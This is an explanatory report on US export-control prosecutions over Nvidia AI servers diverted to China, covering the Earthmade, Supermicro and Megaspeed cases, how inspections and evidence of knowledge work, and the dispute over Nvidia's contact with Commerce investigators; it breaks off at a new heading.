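Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry near Los Angeles, had a more convincing cover than a property firm would, because a large order from a server seller would not look strange to a manufacturer. Kovar (2026) found in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the company's website offered a wide range of servers and that it appeared to resell several Nvidia products.

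Agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. He allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others gave American manufacturers false documents naming acceptable customers in countries that needed no licence, then sent the servers to China through places including Malaysia and Singapore. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), the indictment alleges that Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024, and that they were shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. In March, an alleged co-conspirator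 reportedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

This time the FBI took part, along with DCIS and BIS. Roman Rozhavsky, who also spoke for the bureau in the Houston case, credited an FBI investigation and said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". IANS's and Kovar's accounts of the indictment mention only a buyer based in China. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the buyer was the government, because the licence requirement also covers private Chinese companies.

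The department did not disclose how the case began. It may have started with the email to the Malaysian official, but why he received it and when American agents first saw it are not public. The arrest came about two and a half years after that email. News reports from early October mention no plea, and Kovar's article includes no response from Lui or his company to requests for comment.

### What the dollar figures measure

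The headline figures for Earthmade and Janford measure different things, so the 77-fold gap between them doesn't show the companies' relative size. Earthmade's $300 million is the value of goods, while Janford's $3.89 million is the total of wire transfers that the Tampa defendants allegedly received from China. Tom's Hardware mistakenly reported the $3.89 million as the total value of the Janford transactions.

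A rough estimate suggests that the Janford goods were worth considerably more. In the Houston case, Hsu agreed to pay Lenovo an average of about $23,000 per chip for a mix of H100s and H200s. At that price, 50 H200s would cost nearly $1.2 million. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, a common arrangement, their chips would add over $1.8 million. That would leave less than $900,000 for 400 A100s, or about $2,200 each, an implausibly low price. The customers may have paid part of the price in another way, or not yet paid for the shipments that agents stopped.

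According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. This money may have paid for some of the servers in the $300 million, so adding the two figures could count those servers twice. The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, and at that price $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers.

None of these figures is profit. If a defendant is convicted, ECRA forfeiture covers gross proceeds, so the money received would be a better starting point for estimating the forfeiture than the value of the servers.

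### How payments and paperwork show knowledge

Since ECRA requires willfulness, prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew both that the chips were going to China and that sending them there was unlawful, which they can rarely do with a single document.

Bank transfers are most useful as evidence of where the chips were going. A company that tells its supplier the chips are for an American or Thai customer will struggle to explain why the money came from China. The transfer can also show who was really buying. In the Tampa case, the money laundering charges make the payments part of the alleged crime as well as evidence of it. But a wire from China is evidence of what someone knew only if that person saw it. Raymond could have received an ordinary payment from Janford, a Florida company, without knowing who had funded it. Prosecutors will need other evidence, such as messages or testimony,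 to connect him to the customers in China.

Earthmade's payments are harder to interpret because they came from Malaysia, where the servers were supposedly going. It is odd for a shipping company to pay for cargo, since it normally charges to move goods that someone else has bought. BIS's red flags for exporters include a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Still, a trading company might have innocent reasons to pay through a shipping company, so the transfers are suspicious but don't show where the servers went.

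A false end-user statement also suggests a motive, because people seldom invent a customer unless the real one would cause a problem. In another case, from March 2026, the Department of Justice alleged that three defendants named Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China. Exporters usually argue that they believed what a customer told them, but that defence is weaker if the supposed customer never paid or never received anything.

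The shipping records for the 27 servers could supply much of the remaining evidence. The packing list indicated that the servers contained GPUs that could not go to China without a licence, so anyone who read it knew the rule, but it doesn't show that Lui intended to break the rule. The email of March 2024 is evidence that the servers reached China, but someone other than Lui wrote it after the sale. Lui's lawyers may also try to have it excluded from the trial. American courts generally admit a co-conspirator's statement against a defendant only if it was made during the conspiracy and to further it, and it isn't obvious how telling a Malaysian official about the shipment would have furthered the conspiracy. Prosecutors could look for another legal basis for admitting the email, or for a witness who can say what Lui knew.

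An earlier case near Los Angeles involved all these kinds of evidence. In August 2025, the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over chips worth tens of millions of dollars. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), their company, ALX Solutions, received "numerous payments" from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million. Prosecutors also pointed to a falsely labelled shipment in December 2024. Agents then searched the office and seized Geng's and Yang's phones, where they say they found messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade US export laws. If the messages are as described, they are stronger evidence than the payments or the label because they concern both the chips' destination and the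 export laws.

### The people outside the United States

All five defendants in the Tampa and Earthmade cases lived in the United States, where agents could arrest them and search their premises. The department announced no charges against the two Malaysian shipping companies, the Chinese buyers or the person who sent the email. Some may be cooperating or under sealed indictment, and some may have done nothing wrong. But even a strong case against them would be hard to bring.

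American agents cannot serve a subpoena on a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, but they can ask a Malaysian company for its records or ask the Malaysian government to obtain them, which often takes months. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and in 2024 sending an American chip from Malaysia to China was not clearly a crime under Malaysian law. Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips in July 2025, well after the shipments in the Earthmade indictment.

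The host government can act on its own. Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* that customs officers there had found restricted chips inside 30 servers and suspected a network of using the country as a transit hub. Such seizures can stop goods that are still in Malaysia, but they cannot recover servers that reached China two years ago.

This makes the American buyer the easiest person to prosecute, but perhaps also one of the easiest to replace, because a customer in China who loses one front company can look for another. Convicting the buyer can still do lasting damage to a network if he cooperates and identifies the people who paid him.

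### When a domestic sale becomes a crime

A company in Alabama can sell H200s to a company in Florida without an export licence because nothing leaves the country. The seller commits a crime if he willfully takes part in a plan to export the chips illegally, even if they never leave. The sales by Lenovo and Raymond may therefore have looked much alike on paper. The legal difference is that Raymond allegedly knew about the plan. A seller who learns of such a plan only after the sale has not committed a crime by selling, but can commit one by knowingly helping afterwards, for instance by servicing the smuggled machines.

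A seller needs a licence to export an advanced chip to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, but not to sell the same chip to a Chinese-owned company in San Jose. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such buyers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, on 25 November. Some of the chips were then leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. The US government has not accused either firm of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

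*Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises the findings of an analysis that C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, did for CBS. RiCloud, in San Jose, is a unit of Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company whose chief executive reportedly has a degree from a Chinese military university. RiCloud is also an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to high-end chips. It recently agreed to lease Nvidia-powered servers, apparently worth $120 million, to a Taiwanese whiskey company that made a profit of $609,000 last year.

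At that rate, the whiskey company would need 197 years of profits to pay for the lease. A careful exporter would ask who was financing the deal and who would use the servers. There might be an innocent explanation, such as outside investors or a plan to rent out computing power. Leasing does not avoid the export rules, because sending a server abroad is an export even if the American company still owns it.

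Aivres is the larger exporter. According to Asia Times, The New York Times found that it sent at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, which ultimately served customers including the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba. Deutscher and Asia Times call Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, but PC Gamer, citing The Wall Street Journal, says Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres is not on the list. It took its present name after the United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023, according to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary that also mentions federal investigations.

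Aivres bought 32 racks of Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold them to an Indonesian telecoms company. INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, then gained access from abroad to the roughly 2,300 chips. Lawyers considered this legal in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. The chips stayed in Indonesia, so there was no smuggling to China to prosecute.

The same deal would need a licence under BIS's November 2026 rule, because the rule covers Indonesia and four other countries, and Aivres's California address would not exempt an Indonesian customer. The remote-access limit could also apply, since even 2,300 of the older H100s would be about three times the limit. An exporter who knew about the Chinese user and shipped without a licence could now face charges even if the chips never left Jakarta.

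The rule has already affected the market. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping GPU servers to four Southeast Asian countries, perhaps temporarily. She also cites CNBC, which found an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips for sale after the announcement, including thousands of B300s. Their owners had apparently intended them for data centres serving Chinese companies and now need other buyers.

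## The Supermicro case and the limits of inspection

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, of conspiring to send the company's servers to China. Unlike Hsu, who lied to his supplier from outside the company in the Houston case, Liaw allegedly helped deceive Supermicro's compliance staff while he sat on its board.

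Prosecutors referred only to a "U.S. Manufacturer". Supermicro, which is not a defendant, identified itself as the manufacturer the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

### What prosecutors allege

Liaw, a 71-year-old American, was Supermicro's senior vice president of business development. The indictment also named two Taiwanese citizens. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from Supermicro's office in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". All three faced charges of conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The ECRA charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two carry up to five years each.

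The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

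Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which it put a figure on the diversion. The total for the whole scheme could be much higher. News reports often treat all $2.5 billion worth as diverted, but some of those servers may have been assembled elsewhere or never sent on.

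Earthmade's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or about 14,500 GPUs if each held eight. That is twice as many chips as Hsu agreed to buy from Lenovo. The real number may be lower, because servers with newer chips generally cost more.

The indictment covers Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). When the government relaxed its policy on the H200, it did not give Chinese buyers access to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The change would therefore help Liaw's defense less than it might help the Houston defendants.

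### Pleas, a delayed trial and a fourth defendant

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, and Judge Edgardo Ramos set the trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. In June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response might include documents that would help the defence. The judge moved the trial to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026).

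Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October under a deal with prosecutors. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists the four counts he admitted as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment did not include the obstruction count. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) gives his sentencing date as September 2027. As with Hsu, the date may be so late because prosecutors want him to testify first.

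On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses the defendants of diverting servers partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers. One of the companies Shao owns develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department's announcement as reported in AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

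| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Supermicro executive who arranged sales | Pleaded not guilty, trial due in March 2027 |
| Chang | Taiwan manager who interfered with audits | Fugitive |
| Sun | Broker who prepared dummy servers | Pleaded guilty, sentencing in September 2027 |
| Shao | Financier and buyer for Megaspeed | Fugitive |

The fullest account of the new allegations is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on the department and the Associated Press. Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that Megaspeed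 was the real buyer. Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business".

If the message is genuine, it is strong evidence that Liaw knew the named customer was false. It is weaker evidence that he knew the servers were going to China, because Megaspeed is in Singapore. Prosecutors also cite a screenshot Liaw sent Shao of a New York Times article about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. But the article appeared in October 2025, months after the alleged Japanese order, so it is little evidence of what Liaw knew when he placed the order. Sun could testify about what Liaw knew at the time, but Liaw's lawyers would tell the jury that Sun has a motive to help prosecutors in order to get a shorter prison sentence.

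### Dummy servers and a "friendly" auditor

Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious of Company-1, and as its purchases increased, they held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, working with Company-1's executives to manage access to the sites, and helping to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

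The auditors also needed to see servers. Prosecutors say the group filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers after the real ones had left for China. Supermicro audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were displayed again for Commerce Department officials, who planned a post-shipment verification (an end-use check made after delivery) in December 2025.

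Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the brokers at work. The Justice Department called this an attempt to pass the inspection by Commerce officials but did not say whether it succeeded.

Keeping the servers in a warehouse was odd. AI servers are valuable because they can run almost continuously, and they lose value as newer chips come out. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on servers and leaves them in boxes is wasting its money, unless its data centre is late or it plans to resell them. An auditor could reasonably have asked why the machines were not running and requested electricity bills, which would have been harder to explain away than a lease.

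### What an inspector can establish

An inspector walking through a warehouse sees only boxes or, at best, server cases. The valuable parts of an AI server are hidden inside. In a typical machine, the baseboard lies under large metal heat sinks, in a case that weighs more than 100 kilograms. The serial number on the outside is meant to identify the server, but someone can move the sticker to another machine.

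Avellar and Grunewald argue that an inspector needs a record of which chips should be present. Supermicro knew what it had sold to Company-1, so its auditors could have had such a record, with a complete list of serial numbers. But the list would not help if they compared it with stickers that someone had put on dummies.

Inspectors can check more reliably by opening the case and comparing the numbers on the boards with the manufacturer's records, or by switching the server on and reading the identifiers stored in the GPUs. An empty replica would fail either test. A more sophisticated smuggler might alter the software to report false identifiers, but recent Nvidia chips contain cryptographic keys that can help prove their identity. Proposals to verify a chip's location remotely depend on similar methods.

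Opening every server would take far too long, and running them all would usually be impossible in a warehouse. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them would need 10 megawatts. But inspectors can test a random sample. If a fraction *p* of a large stock is fake and they test *n* machines, their chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one machine in ten is fake, testing 29 gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake, and if all of them are fake, one test is enough. With so many dummies in this case, the deception should have been easier to detect, as long as the inspectors chose the machines themselves and did more than read the labels.

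Sampling cannot solve the problem of timing. US officials generally need the host government's agreement to visit, and the site's owner usually has to let them in, so inspections often come with some warning. Company-1's associates allegedly had enough time to relabel their dummy servers. Even if all the servers are real on the day of the visit, the owner can ship them to China the next week. An owner of several sites could also move the same servers from one to another ahead of the inspectors. Officials could reduce these risks with unannounced visits, repeat visits and simultaneous checks of all of a buyer's sites, but BIS has few officers to make them.

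Even a perfect inspection would miss a Chinese company renting the chips remotely. To detect that, officials would need the data centre's customer and payment records, and perhaps its network logs.

### How the FBI and BIS built the case

The FBI, BIS and the National Security Division investigated the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department did not credit HSI. The FBI was more prominent here than in Houston, where BIS agents did most of the work described in the public documents. Roman Rozhavsky, the bureau's counterintelligence chief, said "the FBI's investigation revealed" the conspiracy and called export violations one of the bureau's highest priorities. The bureau's New York counterintelligence and cyber staff worked on the case with help from San Francisco.

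BIS could check the licensing records, and the department says neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had a licence for these exports. The Commerce inspection also produced useful evidence, whether or not the replicas fooled anyone, because moving stickers onto them is hard to explain as a paperwork mistake. If prosecutors can connect Liaw to the preparations, the footage will help them show willfulness as well as diversion.

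The department did not explain how the case began. It may have grown out of an earlier inquiry into Supermicro's accounts. In August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research, which bets on share prices falling, criticised the company in a report for rehiring Liaw, among other things. The Justice Department sent Supermicro subpoenas afterwards, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026). Prosecutors from the Manhattan office's securities fraud task force are also working on the smuggling case. Neither fact shows that the accounting inquiry uncovered the exports, and the task force may be involved simply because Supermicro's shares trade publicly. The case could also have begun with the December check, but BIS may already have suspected Company-1 when it arranged the visit.

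Much of the evidence is probably in Asia, and the Justice Department thanked its Office of International Affairs, which handles requests to foreign governments. Taiwan is also investigating, and in July 2026 it detained four Supermicro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged AI server export scheme, according to *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (Prior, 2026). It is unclear whether the two countries are investigating the same servers. Taiwanese cooperation matters in Chang's case because the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

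### What sellers must ask

American sellers may not go ahead with a sale if they know it involves a violation, but they don't have to guarantee that a customer will never smuggle. Being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing. Officials can infer knowledge if a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids finding out, according to the regulations quoted in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

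Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller can generally rely on what the customer says if nothing about the sale is suspicious. A red flag creates a duty to ask questions. Common ones are a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a customer who won't discuss the end use, and a buyer who turns down routine installation or training. In May 2025, BIS added red flags specific to AI chips, including a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. A seller who can't resolve a red flag should stop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

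"Self-blinding" means avoiding bad information so that one can later deny knowing it, for example by telling sales staff not to ask where servers are going. It gives a company no protection, and BIS treats it as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty.

By this standard, Supermicro's compliance staff did several things right. They noticed that Company-1 was buying a great deal, stopped shipments and asked for an audit. But executives with an interest in the sales could allegedly get a hold lifted and influence who did the audit. A company can reduce that risk by requiring people outside the sales department to choose the auditor and approve the release of any held shipment.

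The alleged Japanese order shows another weakness. Companies usually check the customer named on the order, so the paperwork can pass every check if a blocked buyer gets a respectable company to order for it. To catch this, the seller would have to ask why the company suddenly wanted 1,000 servers, who was paying and where the servers would be installed.

BIS's guidance also warns that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. In a civil case, Supermicro might therefore be liable if Liaw knew where the servers were going, even if he hid it from his colleagues. Supermicro could answer that its executives had worked against it and that its compliance staff had tried to stop the sales. BIS could take that into account when setting a penalty.

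### The senators' letter and the companies' replies

On 23 March 2026, four days after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026), they asked Commerce to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They also wanted buyers to make commitments that outsiders could audit, and to lose their licences automatically after a verified breach.

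The senators were especially critical of Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025, when the company was lobbying against export restrictions, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of Nvidia's largest systems weighed nearly two tons. Prosecutors now allege that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers were on their way to China that month. The senators noted that Singapore was already investigating possible diversion and that Malaysia's GPU imports had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year. They asked Commerce to find out whether Nvidia's statements were materially misleading.

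Huang's statement now looks wrong, but that doesn't prove he knew it was false when he made it. A server's size is also poor evidence that nobody can smuggle it, since freight companies move heavier goods every day.

The senators argued that if Nvidia could not detect diversion through Southeast Asia, it could hardly be trusted to police direct sales to China. Their worry about Nvidia's oversight of its partners is reasonable, but Supermicro sold these servers, and its executives allegedly helped hide the real buyers. Nvidia would have had to detect the diversion despite false documents that had already misled the seller. Direct sales to licensed Chinese customers pose a different problem, because the destination is known but it may be unclear who uses the chips there.

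After a second indictment in late March, over servers allegedly bound for China through Thailand, Nvidia said the defendants had "failed to clear our diligence process" and received no GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. If so, Nvidia stopped at least one suspicious purchase. We can infer little from that about the Supermicro case, because the chips there were already inside another company's products.

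Supermicro says it was deceived. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, called the company a victim in a March letter to investors, and the company cut ties with all three men. In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, and no evidence of sales of controlled products to banned companies or people.

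As Gerut points out, Supermicro disclosed few details. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and "a selection" of other customers who had bought restricted products, so they did not check every sale. The company fired or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies. It didn't say whether any of them had dealt with Company-1.

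After its auditor, EY, resigned in 2024, Supermicro ran an internal review that included 11 export transactions. The reviewer found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Prosecutors say the scheme was already under way at the time. Eleven transactions may have been too few to reveal it, especially if the paperwork looked right.

The senators wanted BIS to verify end users independently and in person before reauthorising any licence. That would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a seller's executives can influence its audit. In-person checks would not be enough, because the dummies in December were allegedly prepared for government inspectors. Officials would also need to pick machines at random, open them or switch them on, and return later with little warning.

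## The Megaspeed inquiry in Singapore

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that operates data centres with Nvidia chips. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the chips it bought went on to China. Prosecutors brought the first charges over Megaspeed on 8 December 2026, when they added Shuwei Shao to the Supermicro case and accused him of diverting servers on Megaspeed's behalf. They did not charge Megaspeed or Alice Huang, its former executive. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

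Megaspeed is a harder target than the companies in Houston and Tampa because it runs real data centres and bought far more equipment. Between June 2024 and February 2026 it bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on trade records. At the price of Earthmade's servers, that would buy about 17,000 machines with 137,000 GPUs in total. The real number is probably lower, since newer servers cost more and Megaspeed may have spent some of the money on other equipment.

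### The official account

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement about Megaspeed on 17 November 2026, after a week of heavy news coverage. They said they don't usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, without saying which reports they meant.

Commerce reportedly opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

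Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told lawmakers that US authorities asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). So Nvidia probably knew that the government was interested in this customer months before BIS sent its broad request.

It made sense to ask for the sales records before the visit. With a list of what Megaspeed had bought, agents could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines. If one machine in fifty had gone to China, asking for 100 of them would give this chance of finding at least one missing:

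1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

An 87 percent chance is good for a day or two of work. But it depends on Megaspeed producing each machine promptly, and checking any machines in other countries would require a separate visit and another government's consent. The departments didn't say how many machines the officers examined or whether any were missing.

They also called Alice Huang the chief executive at the time of the interview, which doesn't quite fit what prosecutors said three weeks later. The December indictment describes a Megaspeed executive, "Owner-1", who stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but allegedly "maintained a leadership role". *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) notes that this person's corporate history matches Huang's. *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits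 Times, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Owner-1 is Huang.

Alice Huang's position at Megaspeed could matter in court because American judges generally admit an employee's statement against a company only if it concerned the employee's work and was made while the employee still had the job. If she had really left before she spoke to the agents in June 2025, Megaspeed could argue that what she told them did not count as the company's own statement.

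### When the sellers stopped

The departments said Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025. But Teter told two House committees under oath that he ordered the block in October, according to *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), Sharpe Research's analysis of the transcript.

If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, it acted within weeks of the BIS request. If it stopped in October, Megaspeed could still buy from Nvidia for about four months after agents had questioned its executive. The dates may differ because Nvidia stopped some sales in June and the rest in October. Nvidia's internal records should show when sales stopped, and BIS has presumably seen at least some of them.

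Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, well before either date, but the trade records show purchases until February 2026. Megaspeed may have ordered some of that equipment earlier or bought it from other companies. Nvidia's list can stop indirect sales only if server makers and distributors also apply it and the buyer orders under its own name. The buyer did not use its own name in the Japanese order alleged in the Supermicro case.

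Nvidia blocked Megaspeed because the company refused to open some boxes, according to Fortune's coverage of Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, which is linked in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). After the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, such a refusal is a good reason to stop selling, though it doesn't show what was in the boxes.

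### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

On 9 November, eight days before the joint statement, The New York Times reported that Commerce's work on the case "came to a sudden halt" in late 2025. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the passage. Most of the Times's details came from unnamed officials.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules. Some officials still thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce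 to pause its investigation and took over the case.

Bloomberg reported that the investigators received two orders, and YAC News presents that report alongside the Times account. The first order required them to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and it came weeks after Teter had phoned him. The second barred them from naming Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the first order or on what authority, and Kessler did not answer reporters' questions about it.

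The second order may have had an ordinary purpose, since naming a company can alert it to the investigation, or harm it if it is innocent. But investigators usually have to name a company to get its records from a bank, a supplier or a foreign government. If the order also covered those requests, it would have made the investigation much harder.

Commerce, Nvidia and Megaspeed all deny doing anything improper. A BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", and a Commerce official said Kessler never told the agents to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment.

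A Commerce official also told Reuters about the August contact, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Nvidia doesn't deny contacting the department, so there is little doubt that the contact took place, but its purpose and effect are much less certain.

Companies often talk to export investigators through their lawyers, and Nvidia had records the agents needed. It is less common for a lawyer to call the political appointee in charge and then mention his permission to the agents. An agent could take that as pressure even if neither man intended it. The agents also had good reason to refuse a meeting, because their questions might have revealed what they were looking for. Nvidia was a witness with an interest in the outcome, since investigators could ask what it had known about its customer.

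### Did the email end Commerce's inquiry?

The events of 2025 came in roughly this order:

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| May | BIS asks Nvidia for sales records | Joint statement |
| June | BIS and Singaporean officers visit Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| August | Teter emails the agents | Unnamed Commerce official |
| September | Singapore asks the United States for help | The Washington Post |
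| October | Nvidia blocks sales to Megaspeed | Teter, under oath (June in the joint statement) |
| October | Officials brief President Trump on a suspected Chinese spy's link to Nvidia's chief executive | Unnamed sources |
| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at Justice's request | Unnamed sources |

The email came before the pause, but so did several other things that could have caused the pause. YAC News makes a similar point about the order to go through Kessler, which followed Teter's call but may have had another cause.

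The fear of taint would link the email to the transfer most directly. If the agents stayed on the case, a defence lawyer could later argue that an interested company had influenced them, and could ask for their messages with Nvidia. Judges rarely throw out charges for that alone, but prosecutors would prefer to avoid the argument. Giving the case to investigators who had not received the emails would reduce the risk. If this explanation is right, the email took the case away from Commerce, but Nvidia gained little from it, because the inquiry went to the department that can bring criminal charges.

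A second possibility is that the inquiry had turned up evidence of a crime, in which case it eventually had to go to the Justice Department. The departments implied this by saying that Justice took the lead after the June visit. But that does not explain why Commerce had to stop, since BIS agents did much of the work in the Houston case, which ended in federal charges.

The suspected spying could also explain the transfer. The unnamed sources said the matter had reached the president by October. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, and prosecutors may not have wanted a separate Commerce inquiry running alongside a counterintelligence one.

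The best evidence would be the Justice Department's request to Commerce, including its date and reasons. A list of the steps agents planned and then dropped would show whether the pause did any harm. Without these documents, the taint explanation is plausible, and some officials apparently believed it at the time. The claim that Nvidia got the investigation stopped goes further than the evidence, since Teter did not ask anyone to drop the case in any of these accounts.

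Even a well-meant pause can hurt an investigation, because a warehouse operator can ship out its servers in a few days, while a new team may need months to read the files and meet the witnesses. Former officials have described other cases that stalled after Commerce investigators took them to the FBI.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

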